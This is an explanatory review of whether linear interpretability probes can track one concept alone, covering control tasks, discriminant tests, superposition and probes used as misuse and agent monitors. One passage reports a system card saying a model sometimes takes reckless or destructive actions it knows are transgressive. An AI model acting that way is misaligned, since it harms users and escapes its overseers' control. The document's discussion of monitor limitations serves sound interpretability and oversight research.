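# Whether interpretability probes can track a single concept in shared representations

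## Probes, concepts and distributed representations

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of a neural network's input from the intermediate values the network computes. Researchers use probes to find out what information a network holds and where in its processing, and AI companies have begun to run them on deployed models. Probing is part of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two approaches to interpretability. Reverse engineering divides a network into parts and then tries to describe what each part does. Concept-based interpretability, which includes probing, starts from a human concept and looks for something in the network that corresponds to it.

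Each layer of a neural network turns the vector of numbers it receives into a new vector, called the layer's activation for that input. In a language model, each layer computes one activation vector for every token (a word or a piece of a word), usually with thousands of entries. A concept is any property of the input, or of the model's own state, that people can label, such as whether the text is in French, the writer is angry, or the statement is true.

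### A probe for service sentiment

Restaurant reviews are a convenient example because most of them contain several opinions at once. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) uses 2,299 OpenTable reviews, and crowd workers labelled the sentiment of each towards food, service, ambiance and noise. One of its toy examples praises the lobster and the decor but complains of a rude waiter, so food is positive and service negative. Crowd workers also rewrote the reviews to change one aspect at a time. In the toy example, one rewrite makes the waiter friendly, and another makes the lobster terrible while the waiter is still rude. The rewrites brought the collection to 15,089 texts.

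Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model represents the reviewer's opinion of the service. The researcher runs a few thousand labelled reviews through the model, leaves the model itself unchanged, picks a layer, and averages the token activations of each review into a single vector h. The probe gives the review the score

s(h) = w·h + b

where w holds one weight for each entry of h, w·h is the sum of the entries multiplied by their weights, and b is a constant that shifts every score up or down. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far along that direction a review lies. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, fits probes of this form to the CEBaB reviews, after rescaling the entries of h. At Google DeepMind, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, use it as the simplest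 of their detectors for requests that would help with cyberattacks.

Training a probe means choosing w and b, and two methods are common. Logistic regression uses the function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) to convert the score into a probability that the service was good, then adjusts w and b to minimize the average of −log(probability of the correct label). The difference of class means is a cruder method that averages the activations of all reviews with good service, does the same for all reviews with bad service, and sets w = μ(good) − μ(bad). This w includes every average difference between the two sets of reviews, even those unrelated to service. Logistic regression can give an unrelated difference little weight if it doesn't improve the prediction, but nothing in the method discourages using it where it does.

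Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced linear probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* and compared them to thermometers, which take readings at many places without altering what they measure. They attached a separate linear classifier to successive layers of ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into categories. The probes' error rate fell at almost every step, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last layer they probed. No layer can contain more information about the photograph than the layer before it, but the network rearranges that information until a linear classifier can use it. A successful linear probe is therefore evidence that the concept is present and easily accessible at that layer. It is weaker evidence that the network has learned the concept. In a small network for handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that random, untrained layers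 were enough to reduce the probe's error from 8% to 2%.

A probe's failure can also mislead, because its accuracy depends a good deal on how the researcher defines the labels. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, describe a model trained on the moves of the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to distinguish black stones from white ones reached only 62 to 75% accuracy. When the labels were changed to "my stone" and "your stone", linear probes on the same model reached 99%.

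Some papers use a classifier mainly to find a direction. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) define a concept activation vector as the normal to a hyperplane that separates the activations of examples with a concept from those of examples without it. For the probe above, that vector is w, up to its length. To get a vector for "striped", they train a linear classifier on pictures of striped things against random pictures. They then report the share of zebra pictures for which a small step along the vector would raise the network's score for "zebra". Even a random set of pictures yields a vector, so they repeat the training, typically 500 times, and keep only the concepts whose results are consistent.

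Kim and colleagues also used the vectors to sort pictures. When they ranked images of stripes by similarity to a vector for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes. The vector evidently represented suits as well as executives, so it was not specific to "CEO".

### Scoring the probe

The researcher tests the probe on reviews not used in training. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots, for every threshold, the share of good-service reviews that score above it against the share of bad-service reviews that do. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen good-service review scores higher than a randomly chosen bad-service one. For example, if three good-service reviews score 2.1, 1.4 and 0.3, and two bad-service reviews score 0.5 and −1.0, then five of the six pairs are in the right order (all but 0.3 against 0.5). The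 AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and ranking every good-service review above every bad-service review gives 1.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it is of limited use to an operator who needs a threshold. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) reports on monitors for language-model agents. One monitor, which combined activations with observable signals, reached an AUROC of 0.957 on one dataset but caught only 64% of the cases it should have at a threshold chosen to keep false alarms within 5%. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 55% for the best language model used as a classifier.

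### Local and distributed representation

If the model had one neuron for service and another for food, the researcher could track service simply by finding its neuron and reading it. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, call this a local representation, with one computing element for each thing the network has to represent. In a distributed representation, each thing corresponds to a pattern of activity over many elements, and each element is part of the patterns for many things.

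Hinton and colleagues' main argument for distributed representations is that they generalise without extra machinery. Suppose a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. It stores this fact by changing the connections that lead out of the units active in the chimpanzee pattern. The gorilla pattern uses many of the same units, so the network's output for gorillas also shifts towards liking onions. If the network then learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, corrections weaken the connections from the part of the pattern that all apes share, and the liking for onions comes to depend on the part specific to chimpanzees. Hinton and colleagues point out that a designer could prevent all interference by giving the items orthogonal patterns, so that a change to one has no effect on the others, but this would also prevent the generalisation. In their account, overlap between related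 things is much of the reason for using a distributed code.

Later work on trained networks supports this general picture. Researchers found that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated kinds of input, and Sharkey and colleagues cite this as a reason not to treat the neuron as the natural unit of analysis.

The ape example might carry over to the reviews. A network that represents praise for lobster and praise for a waiter with overlapping patterns can apply what it learns about one to the other. The patterns would then have a common part, something like "the reviewer is pleased", and a further part that distinguishes food from service. This is only an analogy, though Klein found the service and food directions well aligned in the activations of the models he tested.

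Linear probes make sense only if concepts correspond to directions, an assumption known as the linear representation hypothesis. Its best-known early evidence came from word vectors, the lists of numbers by which language models encode words. Mikolov and colleagues observed in 2013 that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman", as if a single direction stood for gender. Elhage and colleagues gave the idea its current form in 2022, when they proposed that networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space. Lee and colleagues separate a strong version, on which all features are linear, from a weak one, on which some are. The strong version has good counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle. The weak version is hard to refute because its defenders can always say that it doesn't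 cover a given counterexample. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) goes further and treats the hypothesis as a family of claims that differ in which representations count as the same. Lee and colleagues recommend that anyone who makes such a claim name the model, the layer, the feature and the dataset, and state whether the claim is that a linear readout can recover the feature or that the model uses it to produce its output. A probe supports only the claim about recovery. Concepts can also interfere with each other even when they are represented linearly. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) derives that a layer can hold exponentially more linear features than it has neurons, which is possible only in superposition, with directions that are not all orthogonal.

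### Sparse autoencoders, erasing and steering

A probe finds only the concept for which somebody supplied labels, whereas a sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second network, trained to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, each with its own direction. Researchers then name a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it. In 2024, for instance, Templeton and colleagues found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. With restaurant reviews, researchers would hope to find separate features for good service and good food.

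Probes and dictionaries don't alter the model. To test whether a direction affects the model's output, researchers edit the activations, mainly in two ways. Erasing removes a concept. If u is the food direction, scaled to length one, the edit h′ = h − (u·h)u sets every review's component along u to zero. Klein instead uses erasure to clean up a probe's input. He estimates the food direction from reviews that agree on service, projects it out, and then fits the service probe. Steering adds a concept. The edit h′ = h + αv moves the activation along a direction v by a distance set by α. When Templeton and colleagues amplified the Golden Gate Bridge feature, the model's text shifted towards the bridge. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) acknowledges that such methods rest on the linear representation hypothesis. Both edits also affect anything else that lies along the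 same direction.

### Whether a score can follow service alone

Let T be 1 if the service in a restaurant review was good and 0 if it was bad, and let N be the same for food. Two hypothetical scores for the reviews are T itself and T + 0.4N, which also depends partly on the food.

| Service | Food | T | T + 0.4N |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | good | 1 | 1.4 |
| good | bad | 1 | 1.0 |
| bad | good | 0 | 0.4 |
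| bad | bad | 0 | 0 |

Both scores rank every review with good service above every review with bad service, so both have an AUROC of 1. Klein, who makes this argument, notes that the same holds for any weight on food between 0 and 1, because reviews with good service score at least 1 and reviews with bad service score at most the weight, which is below 1. But if a reviewer changes only the verdict on the lobster, T does not change, while the mixed score moves by 0.4, two fifths of the gap between good and bad service. Klein calls service the target and food the nuisance, meaning a different concept that may correlate with the target in the data.

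It is unclear whether any score can track service alone if food and service share directions. A service probe might also respond to food because of the reviews used to train it. Restaurants that are good at one are often good at the other, so the probe can rely on food without losing accuracy. The problem could also come from the model, if its activations represent both opinions along nearly the same direction. In that case, choosing the reviews more carefully may not be enough to separate them.

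A score that mixes several concepts does little harm in restaurant reviews, but it can in monitoring. Kramár and colleagues describe work that informed the use of probes to detect misuse in user-facing versions of Gemini, Google's main language model. The model computes its activations anyway, so the only extra computation is the probe itself. But a harmful request about hacking looks very much like a legitimate one from somebody who defends a network, and somewhat like ordinary programming. A probe that responds to the subject of security in general would flag legitimate users. Kramár and colleagues also found that probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones, so good scores on familiar data may not carry over to new data.

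The same problem is harder to check in audits. Klein warns that a concept score that passes every accuracy test may still encode a person's gender or religion. Developers now also use internal readouts to assess their own models. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists sparse autoencoder features among the practical tools of its alignment assessment. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. Supporting that claim requires a readout that responds to the model's own assessment of its actions, but one that responds only to talk of broken rules in the surrounding text could give much the same reading.

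## What it means for a probe to be specific to one concept

Researchers who call a probe specific or selective can mean different things. For the service probe, they might mean that it does much better on real labels than on random ones, or that its score stays the same when only the food changes. They might mean that the model uses the probe's direction when it processes opinions about service. Some want a single neuron or feature that encodes only service. A researcher may also want a probe that responds to service only in written reviews, or one that responds equally in written and spoken reviews. A probe can meet one of these criteria and fail the rest, and researchers sometimes test for one and draw a conclusion about another.

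Monitoring and audits depend mostly on the requirement about food, which is also the strict meaning of specificity. A specific probe's score responds to the target concept and doesn't respond to other named concepts while the target stays fixed.

### Beating random labels

A probe with enough capacity can learn a task by itself, even if the network has done little to represent the concept. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe assigns each word one of 45 grammatical tags. For the control task they drew a random tag for every distinct word in the vocabulary and gave that tag to every occurrence of the word, so "dog" might count as a preposition throughout. These tags follow no grammar. A probe can learn them only if it recognises each word from its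 activation and memorises the tag that goes with it. Control-task selectivity is the difference between the two results:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang trained probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, with about 40,000 sentences.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
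| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the one with 1,000 hidden units also memorised most of the random ones, so its 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo. On the harder task of predicting each word's grammatical parent, a probe of the same size did slightly better on the random version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%). The 1,000-unit tagging probe also made different errors from the linear probe. In singular company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", it often tagged the word ending in -s as a plural. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it picked up signs of plurality and of proper names separately and combined them itself.

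They then compared layers and found that a linear probe was a little more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). They attribute this to word identity, which is easier to read from the first layer and strongly predicts the tag. In this comparison, the control task tests against only one rival, word identity, so a service probe could beat random labels by a wide margin and still track the food.

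High selectivity doesn't establish that a probe succeeds because the activations encode its target, although the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats it as a sign of this. For example, two scores for restaurant reviews could be T and T + 0.4N, where T is 1 for good service and N is 1 for good food. If both are linear readouts of the same activations, the same control probe applies to both. They are equally accurate on the real labels, so their selectivity is identical.

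Researchers can, however, design a control task to test a specific rival explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning will lead to success when patched in elsewhere. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One of the controls therefore shuffles the real labels only among activations at the same position. A probe trained on the shuffled labels can learn only that early positions succeed more often. All 50 real probes beat this control, by an average AUROC of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other, which is good evidence that they detect something besides position.

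Selectivity figures are hard to compare when the control tasks differ. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), the control shuffles labels across whole sequences. On one task, control probes score about 50%, which is chance, while the real probes score nearly 100%. The gap of about 50 points doesn't make these probes twice as good as Hewitt and Liang's linear probe. Hewitt and Liang's control gives a word the same random tag in every sentence, so a probe can memorise the tags and score above chance, which narrows the gap.

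*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects to the reasoning behind control tasks. Its prompting-based probe reached 74.48% accuracy on random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although other experiments in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper faults the measure for assuming that the representation can't help the probe predict random labels, and that any success on the control task is therefore due to the probe alone. The objection is persuasive for word-level controls, where the probe must first get the word's identity from the activation.

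### Holding the target fixed

Psychologists also have to separate correlated concepts, because people who score high on one trait often score high on related ones. In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske distinguished convergent from discriminant evidence for a test. As Klein applies the terms to probes, convergent evidence shows that a score moves with its target, and discriminant evidence shows that it doesn't depend on a related concept once the target is fixed. For example, a service score and a food score may well correlate across restaurants, but among reviews that all praise the service, the service score should not be higher for those that also praise the food.

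Accuracy can't provide discriminant evidence. The table compares the two restaurant scores on four measures.

| Measure | T | T + 0.4N |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC for service, all reviews | 1 | 1 |
| AUROC for service, only reviews where food and service disagree | 1 | 1 |
| AUROC for food, only reviews with good service | 0.5 | 1 |
| Shift when only food changes, divided by the gap between good and bad service | 0 | 0.4 |

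Even a test on reviews where food and service disagree misses the difference, since good service with bad food scores 1.0 on the mixed score and bad service with good food only 0.4. The third measure detects the difference but not its size, since T + 0.01N would also get an AUROC of 1 for food. The last measure, nuisance sensitivity, does give the size. Klein takes the gap between good and bad service from reviews in which food and service are uncorrelated. If they agreed in 90% of the reviews, the average gap for the mixed score would grow from 1 to 1.32, and the same shift would give a sensitivity of only 0.30.

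Real readouts are noisy, and noise can make the mixed score more accurate than T. If both scores carry a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.5, and food and service agree in 90% of the reviews, T has an AUROC of about 0.92 and T + 0.4N about 0.96. The mixed score does better because the food is extra evidence about the service. A researcher who chose the more accurate probe would therefore choose the less specific one. On reviews where food and service disagree, T stays at 0.92 but the mixed score falls to 0.80, so with noise these reviews do reveal the problem. Klein's experiments show that equally accurate probes on real models can also differ several-fold in nuisance sensitivity.

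Klein explicitly requires specificity. Anyone who claims that a direction measures a concept should name plausible nuisances and report discriminant tests for each, if possible using edits that change only the nuisance.

More often, papers only imply the requirement. *What are They Thinking?* (Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues, 2026) builds probes for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. Its positive and negative examples are meant to differ only in whether the concept is present, so a language model writes both to the same sentence template. In one pair for ambition, a man announces that he aims to reach a million followers this year, and a woman posts that she needs the followers to see something. The two sentences share a structure, but they differ in whether the speaker sets a numerical goal, as well as in ambition. The controls the paper describes randomise the labels, randomise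 the embeddings or shrink the probe. None of them holds ambition fixed while varying a rival concept such as goal-setting, so the evidence for specificity depends on how well the examples match.

*Conditional probing* (2021) measures how much information about a property the activations offer beyond a baseline, such as the identity of the word. If the property is service and the baseline is food ratings, a positive result means that the activations contain information about service that food ratings alone don't supply. This is close to a discriminant test, but the probe's score may still depend on food, as it does when the score is T + 0.4N, where T is service and N is food.

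### Whether the model uses the concept

A score could follow service perfectly and still be of no consequence to the model. Neuroscientists have argued about a similar problem since they began to train classifiers on brain activity. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, attack an inference they call the decoder's dictum, on which successful decoding is strong evidence that the brain activity represents the decoded information. (This Klein is Colin Klein, a philosopher, and not the Klein who studied the restaurant probes.)

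Ritchie and colleagues mainly argue that researchers rarely know what information a classifier uses. Most cells in MT+, a brain region specialised for visual motion, encode the direction of motion, whereas fewer than half of the neurons in V1, the primary visual cortex, are sensitive to motion. Yet Seymour and colleagues reported a classification accuracy of 86% from scans of V1 and 65% from MT+. Ritchie and colleagues call linear classifiers "informationally greedy" because they will use any combination of inputs that separates the experimental conditions, including artefacts of how the data reach them. A failure to decode information is also weak evidence that a region doesn't represent it. In macaques, scans of some face-sensitive regions didn't reveal which face the animal saw, although recordings from single neurons showed that those regions strongly represent it.

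Ritchie and colleagues think that checking whether the decoded information predicts behaviour helps but isn't enough, because a region can carry information that merely correlates with what the brain uses.

Researchers can record every activation in an artificial network exactly, so they avoid the coarse resolution of brain scans. But a classifier trained on those activations will still use any information that helps it predict the label. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) shows that, under a mild assumption, a language model's activations contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence does. By the same reasoning, if a review contains information about service, food and noise, its activations do too. The presence of information about one of these concepts therefore doesn't distinguish it from the others.

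Experiments on language models show that a model can represent a property without using it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that probes could reliably recover a linguistic property even when the model couldn't use it for its task. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removed a property from the activations and tested whether the model's predictions got worse. It found that high probe accuracy did not mean that the model used the property.

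### Harding's criteria for representation

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) combines these ideas into three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property. The first is information, which a probe establishes if it predicts the property on new inputs. The second is use. To test it, a researcher edits an activation so that probes predict the property less confidently, without changing anything else, and checks that the output gets worse in the expected way. If a model continues "the man with the children" with "is", and the edit removes grammatical number, the probabilities of "is" and "are" should move closer together. A change from "is" to "was" wouldn't count, because it affects tense rather than number.

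The third criterion, misrepresentation, requires that the activation could represent the property incorrectly. For example, a model might reject the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If so, editing the activation to represent "waltzes" as a noun should make the model accept the sentence.

Philosophers disagree about whether the criteria for representation should include misrepresentation. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves it out, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone don't explain anything. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) matches Harding's information and use criteria to its own standards and calls misrepresentation redundant for its purposes.

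Harding defines specificity through what she calls the control condition, which requires an edit aimed at one property to leave the predictions of probes for all other properties nearly unchanged. She includes it because the same activations can encode many properties. An edit meant to remove grammatical number might also damage what the activations encode about sentence structure, and the output would then get worse because of that damage rather than the loss of grammatical number.

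Harding requires the edit to be specific, but not the probe. A score like T + 0.4N predicts service perfectly, so it would establish that the model has information about service. But her control condition depends on specific probes. If the food probe also responds to service, even an edit that changes only service will change the probe's predictions, and the edit will appear to have damaged the model's information about food.

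### Unit tests for separable concepts

Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, come closer to requiring specificity directly. They turn the philosopher Jerry Fodor's conditions on concepts into four tests. A model should respond to changes in the world as the labels require, treat every instance of a concept as the same type, and keep the parts of a composite concept separable, and those parts should affect the model's behaviour as expected.

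Of Lovering and Pavlick's criteria, separability, which they call modularity, is the closest to specificity. If "ice" consists of "water" and "solid", then after a researcher deletes "solid" from the activation, a probe for "solid" must fail and a probe for "water" must still succeed. Lovering and Pavlick ran their tests on synthetic images in 18 classes, one for each combination of three layouts, three shapes and two kinds of stroke. The models passed the tests for grounding, modularity and reuse of concepts, but the question of causal effect remained open.

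The modularity result needs two qualifications. The default images contain every combination of layout, shape and stroke equally often, so the concepts are uncorrelated by design, which makes probing much easier than it is with restaurant reviews. Lovering and Pavlick also test the whole system, including the probes and the deletion method, and they acknowledge that the same activations could pass with one set of methods and fail with another.

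### One unit for one concept

It would be convenient if a single neuron or feature stood for each concept, and sparse autoencoders are an attempt to find such features. But specific scores don't need specific units. Suppose one neuron's activity is a = T + N and another's is b = T − N. Both neurons respond to service and food alike, so neither is specific. Their average is

(a + b)/2 = T

and a linear probe that gives each neuron a weight of one half tracks service alone.

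Neuroscientists say that neurons like these have mixed selectivity. Rigotti and colleagues argued in 2013, based on recordings from monkey prefrontal cortex, that such neurons are useful to the brain because simple readouts can extract many different things from them. The benefit is greatest if the mixing is nonlinear. For example, no weighted sum of a and b can pick out the reviews in which exactly one of the two opinions is good. With a third neuron c = T × N, which is active only if both are good, the sum a − 2c can pick them out, because it equals 1 when one opinion is good and 0 when both are good or both are bad.

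Mixed selectivity is therefore a strong argument against requiring each unit to carry one concept, but it does not justify a probe whose own score mixes concepts. A probe can recover a single concept from mixed units only if the network has enough different mixtures. With only neuron a, a network could not distinguish good service with bad food from bad service with good food, and no choice of weights would recover T.

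### One modality or all of them

Klein and Harding set no requirement about modality, and Lovering and Pavlick's four tests don't include one. Klein and Harding deal with text, and Lovering and Pavlick deal with images. In each case, the choice of inputs determines the modality before any test begins.

The two possible requirements about modality are both versions of the requirement to hold the target fixed. If the target is "a dog, in any form", modality is a nuisance, so the score should be the same for a photograph of a dog and a sentence about one. If the target is "a dog in the picture", a caption that mentions a dog is the nuisance, and the score shouldn't respond to it. Neither requirement is stricter in general. A researcher has to say which concept the probe is for, and that choice determines the measures.

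### When one concept entails another

Discriminant tests assume that the nuisance concept can change while the target stays the same, which isn't always possible. Every dog is an animal, so a researcher testing a dog probe can't vary "animal" among dogs. The researcher can vary it only among things that aren't dogs, for example by comparing the probe's outputs on cats and cars. If "animal" is the target and "dog" is the nuisance, the researcher can compare dogs with cats but can't vary "dog" among non-animals.

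Suppose the dog probe gives dogs a score of 1, cats 0.4 and cars 0. Strictly by the definition, the probe is sensitive to "animal", though the scores might only reflect how closely each thing resembles a dog. They are good enough for finding dog photographs, but they are poor evidence that the probe's direction represents dogs in particular. Wolves and foxes would test that claim better than cars, because they share nearly all of a dog's features.

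A test of specificity should not require a concept to be independent of its parts. A probe for "ice", for example, should respond when "solid" changes to "liquid". Lovering and Pavlick's modularity test avoids this requirement by comparing the parts with one another, since "water" can remain when "solid" is removed.

Strong correlation causes a milder version of the same difficulty. Harding suggests running the test on a subset of inputs where one property is present without the other. If a researcher still can't change one without changing the other, Harding allows that there may be no fact about which one the activations represent. In that case, even a better probe couldn't determine whether the model represents "good service" or "good restaurant". Because testing might lead to this result, there is reason to attempt it before claiming that the model represents either concept.

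### Testing against named rivals

A probe that passes every discriminant test may still respond to a concept that nobody thought to test. A service probe that does not respond to food might still respond to the price, the length of the review or the politeness of the writer. It is therefore impossible to verify that a probe responds only to its target.

Harding accepts that researchers can control for only a finite set of properties. She advises them to include many, because training another probe takes little effort once the activations are recorded, and controlling for an irrelevant property does no harm. The set should include any property that figures in a plausible explanation of the model's behaviour. Some relevant properties may have no obvious human name, and she points to methods that search the activations for them. Klein also limits the conclusion to the nuisances tested, and regards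 a pass as necessary evidence but not proof.

Limiting a claim of specificity to the concepts and data tested makes it weaker but still useful. Other researchers can check and extend the finding that "the service probe has a nuisance sensitivity of 0.05 to food on these reviews." Calling what the probe found "the model's service direction" implies a guarantee of specificity that no experiment could give. Which rival concepts are important to test also depends on the probe's purpose. For a probe meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, legitimate security work matters far more than message length.

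Requiring a probe to show exactly zero response would be too strict, even for a named rival. Harding expects any change to shared activations to have some effect on other properties, and suggests comparing that effect with the effect of random edits of the same size. Klein makes a similar comparison by editing the input, using placebo edits that replace neutral words with synonyms. If rewriting the verdict on the lobster moves the service score no further than a few synonyms do, that shift can't be distinguished from the probe's ordinary response to wording.

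## How concepts share directions, and when one can be read alone

Image and language networks mostly spread each concept over many units, and the directions of different concepts often overlap. Whether a linear probe can still track one concept alone depends on the geometry of that overlap, and in simple cases we can work out the answer with a little algebra.

### How many filters a concept needs

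In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) measured this spread in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Its units are filters, each of which detects one visual pattern at every position in the picture. Fong and Vedaldi used BRODEN, a set of more than 60,000 images labelled for 1,197 concepts, including colours, materials, parts of objects and whole scenes. For each concept, they trained a linear probe on all the filters in a layer and compared it with the best single filter. The tasks included deciding whether a picture contained the concept and marking the pixels where it appeared.

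Retraining the probe on only the filters with the largest weights showed how many filters a concept needs. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, which has 256 filters, detection stopped improving at about 15 filters for scenes and about 50 for most other kinds of concept. Marking a concept's pixels worked best with 8 filters for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Depending on the layer and the task, the combination of filters matched or beat the best single filter for 76 to 92% of concepts. Most of the exceptions were concepts with few training pictures or very small objects, which made the probe hard to train, so they are poor evidence that one filter represents a whole concept.

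Individual filters also responded to several concepts. One filter in the last layer responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. In the first layer, about 15% of the filters were each the best single filter for at least 20 concepts. This is partly because that layer has only 64 filters for the 682 concepts in the pixel task, so each filter must be the best for 10.7 concepts on average, whatever the network has learned. The probes' weights are better evidence that concepts share directions. Fong and Vedaldi compared these weights by their cosine, which is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are orthogonal. The weights for "dog" had a cosine of 0.81 with those for "cat" and 0.73 with those for "horse".

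### Superposition

Clean neurons seem to be even rarer in language models, where many neurons are polysemantic (they respond to several unrelated features). *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) proposed that this happens because networks store more features than they have dimensions, and demonstrated the effect in networks small enough to draw. One of these networks is trained to compress five numbers, each the strength of one feature, into two and then restore the original five. Its last step is a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero.

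The network stored more features when each occurred less often. When the features were usually present, it gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon.

When five features are arranged as a pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72° apart, with a cosine of 0.31. If only one feature is active, a readout along a neighbour's direction gives 0.31 instead of 0, which Elhage and colleagues call interference. Readouts along the two far directions give −0.81, which the ReLU turns into zero. A small negative offset before the ReLU can remove the 0.31 too, but it also weakens genuine signals. The network benefits from this arrangement when features are sparse, because several are seldom active at once. A linear probe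 sums the contributions of all active features, so it cannot filter out the interference from each one separately.

Elhage and colleagues warned that it was very unclear how far these results would carry over to real networks. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) later took up that question in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, using a similar toy model of up to 10,240 features. When the model stored all its features in superposition, its error fell in inverse proportion to the number of dimensions, largely regardless of how often each feature occurred, because the average squared overlap between packed vectors falls at the same rate. Four families of open language models showed strong superposition and followed the same curve. This is good evidence that large models pack their representations, which they must do to distinguish more than fifty thousand tokens in a few thousand dimensions.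 The evidence is less direct for a concept like good service, which isn't a token.

### Concepts that occupy a plane

The toy models assign one direction to each feature. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that need more than one. They call a multi-dimensional feature irreducible if no rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into two statistically independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. A feature made up of the latitude and longitude of place names could be reducible because its parts are independent, and one made up of a separate direction for each breed of dog could be reducible because its parts never occur together.

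Engels and colleagues grouped sparse autoencoder features with similar directions and examined the activations that each group reconstructed. In GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, they found circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century. Larger models used such circles to calculate. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions about which day comes a given number of days after another. The researchers then moved the day's position on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. They found few other interpretable examples among 1,000 groups and could not say whether such features are rare or their method missed them.

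A linear probe can pick out one concept on a circle without measuring that concept alone. Suppose the seven days of the week are equally spaced on a circle of radius 1, and a probe for "Monday" reads along Monday's direction. Monday scores 1, Tuesday and Sunday 0.62, Wednesday and Saturday −0.22, and Thursday and Friday −0.90. A threshold at 0.8 separates Monday from the other days, but the score also distinguishes Tuesday from Thursday, although neither is Monday. No other weights in the plane can give the six other days the same score, because points with equal scores lie on a straight line, and a line crosses a circle at most twice. The probe would need dimensions outside the plane to do that. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, allow for this by giving a concept with C classes a space of C − 1 directions,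 which would be six for the days of the week. In six dimensions, seven points can all be equally far apart, so a probe can give all the days except Monday the same score.

Engels and colleagues also found that "very early on Monday" moved the activation towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" towards Tuesday, which suggested that the circle also encoded time of day. If it did, a weekday probe would almost inevitably pick up time of day too. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this in Llama-3.1-8B with 22 clock times on each of the seven days. They confirmed the shifts but measured them at no more than 6.3°, compared with 44 to 60° between neighbouring days, and phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Almost all the variation between hours (99.8%) lay outside the weekday plane. Moving an activation along the circle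 barely changed the hour the model predicted, whereas moving it along the part of the early-to-late difference outside that plane changed the prediction by one to two hours. Weekday and time of day therefore overlap much less than the original plots suggested, and a linear probe should be able to separate them easily.

### Angles between moral concepts

Other recent work measures overlap between concepts that people would expect to be related. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained a linear probe for each of the six concerns, such as care, fairness and loyalty, that a theory in moral psychology treats as the foundations of moral judgement. Each probe was trained on 32 pairs of sentences, with one moral and one neutral sentence on the same topic in each pair. In a middle layer of OLMo-2 1B, a small open language model, the average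 cosine between the six probe directions was 0.26. For probes built the same way on six non-moral concepts, including tense, grammaticality and sentiment, the average was only 0.013.

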